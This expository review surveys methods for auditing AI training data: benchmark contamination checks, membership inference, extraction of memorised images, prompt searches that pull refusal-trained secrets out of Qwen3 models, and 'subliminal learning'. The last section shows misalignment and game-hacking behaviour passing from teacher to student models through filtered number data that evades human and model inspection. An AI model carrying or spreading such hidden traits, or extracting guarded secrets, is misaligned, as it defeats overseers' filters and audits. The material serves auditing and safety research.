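Searching for exact copies is easy, but one changed comma can hide a copy. Auditors therefore usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

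Suppose a test includes this question: "A ferry carries 40 cars on each crossing and makes 6 crossings a day. How many cars does it carry in a week?" It has 23 words and therefore eleven 13-grams. The training data contains a reworded version: "Six times a day a boat takes 40 cars across the river. How many cars cross in seven days?" The answer is still 1,680, but the longest run of words the two versions share is "How many cars", so no 13-gram matches. Replacing only the twelfth word of the original, "crossings", with "trips" would also remove every match, because that word is part of all eleven 13-grams.

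N-gram matching also flags text that isn't contaminated. Yang and colleagues show two different group theory questions that match because both have the answer options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

A search can also miss overlap because it leaves out some of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a check that covered the other data sources but skipped one pool of logic problems, which the developers assumed was for testing only. It turned out that 175 of their 450 logic test items shared a 13-gram with the training data. Removing those items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the model, so the overlap had also distorted comparisons between versions.

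Rescoring a model without the matched items shows how much they affected a result. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this for a method of selecting training text. On one corpus, removing 161 of 36,934 test items raised the method's measured advantage from 3.11 to 3.16 points. Word-for-word copies therefore can't explain that advantage, but the check doesn't cover reworded copies.

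### Matching meaning

To find reworded copies, an auditor can convert each test question and training text into an embedding and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Choosing a threshold for flagging matches is difficult. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, a threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 caused many unrelated algebra questions to be flagged.

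They propose using embeddings only to pick out the training texts most similar to each test question, then asking a strong language model whether each one is the same question. They tested this and other methods on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. The table gives F1 scores for US history, where the methods differed most.

| Method | Exact copy | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
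|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram match | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding, then language model | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

A real search has a far higher proportion of unrelated pairs. Comparing the 164 problems of HumanEval, a Python programming test, with 500,000 training files gives 82 million pairs. A method that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce about 82,000 false matches.

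Yang and colleagues also measured how much training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score. They had a language model reword each question until an overlap check no longer flagged it, then trained models on the reworded test.

| Test | Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
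| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Even training on HumanEval solutions translated into C raised CodeLlama 13B's Python score to 48.2%. These gains came under extreme conditions. The MMLU models, for example, were trained on the reworded test 16 times, whereas a real training set may contain a reworded question once among billions of sentences.

Yang and colleagues then searched real datasets for reworded HumanEval problems. They found versions of 31 of the 164 problems in a 4 GB sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, and 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model. Contamination can therefore spread through synthetic data without anyone copying a test. But one of the CodeAlpaca matches is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which any programming course might include, so a match like this doesn't prove that the exercise came from the test.

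### How much counts as contamination

Definitions of contamination vary. *LogitTrace* (2025) calls it explicit when the wording overlaps and implicit when its effects persist after rewording or translation. *DCR* (2025) defines it much more broadly. For example, it treats a test sentence stating that Donald Trump is the 47th US president as contaminated if the training data states that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. By that standard, almost any relevant knowledge would be contamination.

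In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. For each test problem, one language model judged the 100 most similar items from each dataset, and a second checked the pairs that the first had flagged.

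They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. Checking only the most similar item for each problem would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The filters developers commonly use, combined, removed 10.9% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

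Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds, partly because the first judge missed many true duplicates. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At the 5.5% rate, if its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7% of the time. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on how well the second judge removed false matches. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

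They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each test, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. Before this training, it scored 66.0% on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and 46.4% on MBPP.

| Training data | MuSR, duplicated half (%) | MuSR, other half (%) | MBPP, duplicated half (%) | MBPP, other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
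| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Training on duplicates of some MuSR questions helped as much with questions whose duplicates were not in the data as with the others. The model had evidently learned how to solve this kind of puzzle rather than the answers to particular ones. When the model trained on exact copies of MBPP problems, most of the gain was on those problems, as one would expect if the weights stored specific answers. Training on similar items that were not duplicates barely changed the score on either benchmark.

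Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR gain shallow because the score on a related test did not rise. That is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test this hard for the model is unlikely to show improvement. On MBPP, semantic duplicates did raise the score on a related test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

In a further experiment with a more realistic amount of contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half of the test than models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's 11.4-point gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The amount of contamination was based on MBPP,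 whose simple tasks are common in code collections. The search found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated real MuSR scores.

### Copies of pictures

Copies of a picture rarely match pixel for pixel, because websites crop and compress them. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for near-duplicates among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training pictures. They used CLIP to reduce each picture from 786,432 values to a 512-value embedding, and counted two pictures as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a high cosine similarity.

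Measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance between pictures can mislead an auditor checking whether a generated picture is a copy. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the generated pictures closest to a training picture were mostly plain blue skies and green landscapes. Nasr and colleagues therefore counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training picture than to that picture's 50 nearest neighbours. For a blue sky, all 50 distances are small, so the closest match doesn't stand out.

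### Planted strings and truncated questions

An auditor without the training data can still prepare a test in advance by planting a canary, which is a unique string that would be very unlikely to appear by chance. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure, which compares the model's probability for the canary with its probabilities for other strings of the same form:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

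Suppose the canary is a random nine-digit number. If the model assigns it the highest probability of the billion possibilities, its rank is 1 and its exposure is log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits. If the canary is in the middle of the ranking, its exposure is 1 bit, which is no evidence that the model has learned it. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of image models, warns that canaries may lead auditors to underestimate leakage in models that leak little.

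A canary must be in the data before training starts. For an existing test, the auditor can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it writes the rest word for word. If the matching text is long and unusual, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on the question, but a model can complete a predictable question without having been trained on it. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may also have learned the answer from a reworded version and be unable to reproduce the original.

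Another option is to compare how well the model answers the original question and a paraphrase, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) does. Better performance on the original suggests that the model memorised the wording. However, a model can memorise test items without using them to answer, as in experiments by Magar and Schwartz cited in *Excess Separability* (2026).

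### The test-order method

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order in which a test file lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never encountered the file has no reason to prefer it. If the model has memorised that question 18 follows question 17, the beginning of question 18 becomes more likely after question 17. The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, but not its weights or training data:

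1. Divide the file into r shards, which are groups of neighbouring questions.
2. For each shard, compute the log probability of the questions in their published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the shard many times, and compute the average log probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's value to get s_i for shard i.
5. Test whether the mean of the s_i is greater than zero, using

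t = s̄ / (sd / √r)

Here s̄ is the mean of the s_i and sd is their standard deviation. A large t gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model does not, on average, assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

A simpler test shuffles the whole file m times and ranks the published order against the shuffled ones, but its p-value cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1). Reaching 10⁻¹¹ would take about a hundred billion shuffles. Splitting the file into shards avoids this limit because the test can combine small amounts of evidence from many shards.

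As a positive control, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each repeated a known number of times.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.156, 0.462, 0.478 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | Too small to compute |

In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the threshold for detection was about four. The method can therefore miss a test file that appears only once in the training data. A larger model may memorise more and make detection easier, but the controls did not test this.

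Oren and colleagues then examined four public models on eight tests. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If no model were contaminated, the chance of at least one value this low among the 31 combinations of model and test would be about 3%. They called the result borderline and found little evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination.

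The method gives false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance if questions on one topic are next to each other. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. On seven of the eight tests, the method found no significant preference for the published order. The eighth, MMLU, consists of 57 files. They left out 14 of these because the method flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, on them, although neither model could have been trained on the files.

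*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual tests and found contamination in all but one of the models it examined. XQuAD, one of the flagged tests, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, even a clean model could assign the published order a higher probability, so a control like BioMedLM would be especially useful there.

The method also detects a file only if the model was trained on it in its published order. *Excess Separability* notes that the method misses paraphrases, files in a different format, and questions that entered the data one at a time.

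### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the example (for text, the average negative log probability per token) and classify the example as a member if the loss is below a threshold. This method can misclassify common phrases as members because they have a low loss in any model.

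The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this with reference models. The auditor trains many models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have the example in their training set and others don't. The losses on the example form two groups, each of which the auditor approximates with a normal distribution. The score for the model under audit, whose loss is l, is

Λ = p(l | example in training set) / p(l | example not in training set)

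Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the example and 2.3 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.1 is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second, so Λ = e^(−0.5) / e^(−2) ≈ 4.5. If the auditor started with even odds, the probability of membership is now about 82%.

Membership inference attacks have worked poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public text collection called the Pile. In most settings, the attacks barely did better than guessing. Duan and colleagues give two reasons. The models go through a huge dataset only a few times, so a single text has little effect on them. A text outside the training set may also share long passages with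 texts inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

Earlier successes may have come from the way researchers chose their examples. If all the members are articles from before 2023 and all the non-members are from 2024, a rule that labels any article mentioning 2024 a non-member would do well without any information from the model. In 2024, Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested such blind baselines, which classify the texts without querying the model, and found that they could beat published attacks. As with a null input, if the baseline scores as well as the attack, the attack's score is not evidence that the model reveals its training data.

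Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, agree that shortcuts explain many apparent successes, but argue that attacks work when an auditor combines scores from many documents. To see why this is plausible, suppose an attack on one document has an AUC of 0.52, and scores vary independently and normally. Comparing the average score of 1,000 member documents with that of 1,000 non-members would give an AUC of about 0.94. But averaging would amplify a slight difference in topic or date just as much, so the two groups have to match very closely.

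Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the earlier attacks had been too weak. They ran LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, which is too low to settle whether a particular text was in the training data.

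### Membership in image and audio models

Membership inference works much better on small diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 of them, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used LiRA with the loss at a fixed noise level. They identified 71% of members while flagging 1% of non-members. Because the halves were random, the attack could not use the shortcut that blind baselines exploit. The result is consistent with Duan and colleagues' findings because these models went through a small dataset many times. The hardest pictures to classify were those with an identical copy in the dataset, because the copy may have been in the training half even when the picture itself was not.

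Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, examine flow matching, a relative of diffusion that newer image and audio generators use. Training mixes noise x₀ with a data example x₁:

x_λ = (1 − λ) · x₀ + λ · x₁

The model receives x_λ and predicts the direction from the noise x₀ to the data x₁, v = x₁ − x₀. Sesmat and colleagues used each prediction to reconstruct x₁ and compared the reconstruction errors on training and held-out examples. In every setting they tested, the relative gap between these errors was small near pure noise and near clean data, and largest in between.

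For a simple case, they derive where the peak should be. If the noise and the data are normally distributed with variances σ₀² and σ₁² in every dimension, the covariance between the model's input and its target in each dimension is λσ₁² − (1 − λ)σ₀². It is zero at

λ* = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

At this point, no linear rule can predict the direction from the input. The model has to fit finer structure, and it can't easily separate structure shared by all the data from the quirks of single examples. For piano recordings, a more general formula predicted a peak at 0.52, and the observed peak was between 0.5 and 0.6. For photographs of faces, whose encoded values are far from the simple case, the formula predicted 0.45, but the observed peak was between 0.6 and 0.7.

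On the piano recordings, a small classifier that used the errors at 11 values of λ reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for a single error at the peak. The gap grew during training while the loss on held-out data was still falling, so developers who watch only for overfitting would miss it. However, the training and held-out sets contain different compositions, and the classifier might partly be recognising those differences. Running it on a model trained on other music would measure how much of the 0.91 comes from those differences.

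### Extracting training pictures

Extraction provides stronger evidence than membership inference because it produces the copy itself. For each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images from the picture's caption. Different random noise should lead to different images, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. To avoid matching images that merely shared a grey background, they divided each image into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two images by their least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

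They then compared the flagged images with the training pictures and counted 109 near-copies, 94 of which fell within a fixed distance limit. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 duplicates in the training data, but the search had favoured duplicated pictures from the start.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Google's Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures they tried, but this count is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down its list of duplicated pictures. Their tests on unusual pictures give a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and all three were unique in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

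Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found an attack that needs less computation and used it to extract training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Even systems trained on de-duplicated data produced what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image but differ in some parts. Comparing whole images can miss these, so the auditor has to mask the parts that vary.

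The method also relies on aids such as known captions or a searchable training set, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. An outsider without them may extract nothing, even from a model that has memorised many pictures.

### What a failed extraction proves

A successful extraction proves that the model stored something, but a failed one may only mean that the auditor tried the wrong prompts. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned versions of two Qwen3 language models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them. They tested 48 combinations of secret and model version, each with the same 4,096 prompts. The prompts covered every combination of eight options each for the role, the request, the output format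 and the pressure on the model. In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret.

Because they had the complete results, they could calculate what a smaller audit would have missed. If w of N prompts reveal the secret and the auditor tries B of them at random, the probability of missing all w is

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With N = 4,096 and B = 256, an auditor misses a single revealing prompt 93.75% of the time, and misses seven about 64% of the time. Averaged over the 30 leaking cases, the probability of finding nothing was 41%. Most of this came from 13 cases in which no more than seven prompts worked. To have a 95% chance of finding a single revealing prompt, the auditor would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096.

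Feng and Stiller also tried choosing prompts that resembled earlier successes. With 256 prompts, this method found about 28% of the revealing prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but both missed about the same number of leaking cases. The method cannot guide the choice of prompts until one has succeeded.

Finding nothing in a random sample supports only a limited claim. If 256 prompts chosen at random from the 4,096 reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 46 of the 4,096 would reveal anything, but even one such prompt would be enough for an attacker.

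Testing every prompt removes this uncertainty only for those prompts, run the same way. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 342 results changed, and a secret that had seemed safe leaked once. A separate search with different prompts also recovered that secret.

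## Hidden signals in training data written by other models

Developers train models on text that other language models wrote, and this text can contain faint statistical traces of the model that produced it. The new model can acquire some of the original model's traits, even if the text never mentions them. A search for test answers can miss these traces because it looks for text that resembles a known question.

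### The owl experiment

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers often filter the output first to keep unwanted content away from the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that filtering can fail. Their students acquired traits from data that had no visible connection with those traits, an effect they call subliminal learning. The basic experiment has five steps:

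1. Take a base model and turn a copy into the teacher, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each conversation) that tells it to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that breaks a strict format or refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining answers. This copy is the student.
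5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the Nature version of the study, reports that a GPT-4.1 student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Both students trained on numbers from the same base model, so fine-tuning on numbers in general can't explain the difference. Cloud and colleagues also used the base model as a baseline.

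More worrying traits spread in the same way. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers, and its students did too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Another misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned. Students of aligned teachers did not, so training on reasoning alone did not cause the misalignment. Traits also passed through computer code.

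Transfer depended on a shared base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint, such as a cat-loving teacher using extra nines because cats are said to have nine lives, other capable models should have learned from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same earlier version.

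### What reading the data missed

Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and found no sign of the traits. They also prompted language models to classify the data, but this did not work reliably. In-context learning, in which a model receives the examples in its prompt instead of training on them, also failed. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a model could not identify the trait even with hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt.

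Searching for shared words or similar meanings doesn't help here, because the auditor has no test item to compare the numbers with. But these failures are more informative than most audits that find nothing, because the student's new preference proves that the data contained a signal, which makes the datasets their own positive control.

An invented example shows how a signal can escape a reader. Suppose an ordinary model begins a number with 7 in 10% of cases, and the owl-loving teacher does so in 11%. Each number then provides on average only

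0.11 · log₂(0.11 / 0.10) + 0.89 · log₂(0.89 / 0.90) ≈ 0.0008 bits

of evidence about which model wrote it. Over 100,000 independent numbers, the evidence adds up to about 78 bits, or odds of 2⁷⁸ to 1. A person reading a few hundred lines has almost no chance of noticing. Training adds up small differences across the whole dataset.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and the teacher start from the same weights, a single, small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified proof takes a few lines.

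Let the shared initial weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + d, where d is small. For a given input, the Jacobian J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. To a first approximation, the teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by Jd. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

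Δ = η · JᵀJd

The inner product of this change with d measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

dᵀΔ = η · dᵀJᵀJd = η · ‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher and student give the same output on this input, to a first approximation. The argument holds for every input, so number sequences work as well as conversations about owls. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its output then differs from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to d.

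Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits without ever training on pictures of digits or on the outputs that represent the ten digits.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's step, but not that the student moves far enough to pick up much of the trait. Suppose a model has two weights, the trait depends only on the second, and the teacher's weights changed by d = (0, 0.1). The number output depends mainly on the first weight, with J = (1, 0.1). The student's first step is then η · (0.01, 0.001), which changes the first weight ten times as much as the second. By the time the student's output matches the teacher's, its second weight has risen by only about 1% as much as the teacher's did. More varied data would narrow this gap. For example, if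 a second prompt had J = (1, −0.1), only the teacher's weights would match the teacher's output on both prompts.

A student can even lose some of the trait while moving towards the teacher. If the trait's strength were the second weight minus half the first, the teacher would have more of it than the base model, but the student's first step would reduce it. To a first approximation, this can't happen if the teacher acquired the trait in a single gradient step on the trait itself, because d then points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest.

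Real training departs from the theorem in other ways. J changes as the weights change, so the guarantee doesn't extend to thousands of steps. Students usually learn from sampled words, which reveal the teacher's probabilities only roughly. Most training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, which can make the inner product negative. A teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt has the same weights, so d is zero, and the theorem applies only as far as the prompt acts like a small change in the weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) covers training over many steps, again with a digit classifier.

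### Entangled and divergent tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some animal and number tokens are entangled. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activations with a vector for that token. Because the model has far more tokens than dimensions, these vectors overlap, and raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A student model that learns to write "087" more often would then also favour owls.

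Schrodi and colleagues later removed entangled tokens from the training data and found that the trait still transferred. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that hiding these positions from the student mostly removes the transfer. The signal's location is unsurprising, since positions where all teachers agree could hardly reveal which trait a teacher has. Knowing the location also doesn't explain how training on a different digit makes a student love owls.

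Entanglement can still carry a trait under some conditions. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this with a preference for one digit. When the researchers gave the digit an output vector that did not overlap with those of its neighbours, none of the preference leaked. Across 27 vectors, the effect tended to be stronger when there was more overlap (rank correlation 0.73). But 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were number tokens, which made this case unusually favourable to entanglement.

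Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four claims that each need separate evidence: that an animal and a number vary together in the output, that their fixed vectors are similar, that a hidden state reveals the animal, and that this state controls the answer.

### One direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account of how the trait gets from the numbers into the student. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, added to a model's activations, shifts its behaviour. They calculated one for the teacher and one for the student:

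v_teacher = average activations with the trait prompt − average with a neutral prompt

v_student = average activations after fine-tuning − average before

The vectors v_teacher and v_student became steadily more alike during training. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, those numbers hardly affected the student. When they instead added v_teacher without a system prompt, the numbers transmitted the trait. In the trained student, reversing the change along v_student removed more than half of the new preference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise describes the transfer as a drift along one direction that builds up over training.

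On this account, a vector that makes the teacher model talk about owls also happens to shift its choice of numbers. Filtering removes the talk of owls but leaves the shift in the numbers. The student can reproduce that shift by adopting the same vector, which makes it talk about owls too. A student built on a different base model would represent owls differently, so training on the same numbers would not have the same effect.

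The account also predicts which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards 16 animals and found that how well steering worked correlated at 0.752 with how well subliminal learning worked. There was no transfer at all for the four animals where steering never worked.

A single steering vector doesn't explain everything that students learn. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired abilities as well as preferences. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, whereas the best steering vector reached only 48.8%. In another experiment, students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. A single vector may be enough to capture a preference for one animal but not an ability.

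### Low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a Qwen2.5-7B student named its teacher's favourite animal.

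| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the model can match the teacher's numbers most easily by adopting the preference entangled with them.

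The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. A student of a teacher model that favored wolves, trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt but only 12.9% without a system prompt. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect.

However, "artifact" is too strong a word, because subliminal learning also occurs without LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) did not use LoRA and trained only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors. Transfer became stronger, and it appeared in Llama 3 models that had barely shown it before. Subliminal learning in the digit classifier doesn't depend on low-rank training either. In language models, restricting which weights can change, as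 LoRA does, seems to encourage subliminal learning. It also isn't known whether OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which produced the strongest original results, uses LoRA.

### Noise as a test of meaning

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between a trait and the numbers comes from meaning the model has learned or from accidental structure in its weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link that comes from learned meaning but strengthen one that comes from accidental structure, because it creates more of that structure. With the noise, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, across ten random seeds.

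The result supports the idea that shared accidental structure carries the trait, but it isn't conclusive, since noise might also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help separate these explanations. Transfer should shrink if it depends on shared accidental structure, but persist if noise makes models easier to change in general. Hadley and Gultepe did not run this experiment, and they acknowledge that noise may not drive the effect in an unmodified model.

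They also argue that similar traits need not produce similar data, so numbers from a tiger-loving teacher may have little in common with numbers from a lion-loving one. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer among similar ones. A student sometimes moved more towards a related colour than towards its teacher's favourite. Both can be true if the numbers have no meaning of their own but training on them shifts the student's activations in a meaningful direction. Similar colours would have similar directions, and small shifts along similar directions should change the numbers in similar ways.

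### Where the studies conflict

Three of these studies disagree on basic facts, even though their experiments look alike.

| Question | Blank and colleagues | Nief and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trait transfer when all weights are trained? | No, in three models | No | Not tested |
| Does it transfer with plain gradient descent? | No | Yes, much as with Adam | Not tested |
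| Does one steering vector explain transfer from a prompted teacher? | Largely | Not tested directly | No |
| Does it transfer from a prompted teacher in Llama 3.1 8B? | Yes, with LoRA and Adam | Hardly at all | Yes, to almost 100% |

The conflicting results on plain gradient descent matter because the theorem covers that method and not Adam. Blank and colleagues found that under plain gradient descent, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and obscured the teacher's signal. They could not reproduce a concurrent report that plain gradient descent works after tuning.

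The conflict over steering vectors may come partly from how the researchers measured them. Blank and colleagues took the teacher's vector from the trait prompt. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", so it may represent the topic of cats more than a love of them. They also averaged the student's change over the positions where it writes numbers, while Nief and colleagues found the effect concentrated in the system prompt and the markers around it. Neither difference fully explains why a steering vector that Hadley and Gultepe trained directly on a prompted teacher's numbers did not transmit the trait.

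Based on the published settings, Hadley and Gultepe's Llama student received 5,000 updates, while Nief and colleagues' received about 455. This difference in training may not fully explain their different results, because Hu and colleagues saw little transfer in Llama after ten passes through 10,000 examples. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing, was enough to produce transfer.

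### What an audit needs in advance

An auditor who can't find the signal by reading the data can examine the model's computation, which requires access to the model's internals, or trace the data's history, which requires records of where the data came from.

| Audit | What the auditor must have |
|---|---|
| Compare the data's gradients with known directions | The student's base model and a steering vector for each suspected trait |
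| Recover the teacher's prompt from the data | The weights of the teacher's base model, but no list of traits |
| Check who wrote and selected the data | Records of the writer, its base model, its instructions and any later selection |
| Compare the student before and after training | Both versions, and either a suspected trait or a way to interpret the difference |
| Compare the effects of several datasets | The shared base model and varied datasets known to come from one teacher |

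### Gradients of the data

The inequality behind the theorem also explains why gradients might expose a trait. Suppose the teacher adds a vector v to its activations, and let A be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to those activations. The change that would make an ordinary model imitate the teacher is proportional to AᵀAv. Its inner product with v is ‖Av‖², so the data should push the model at least slightly towards v.

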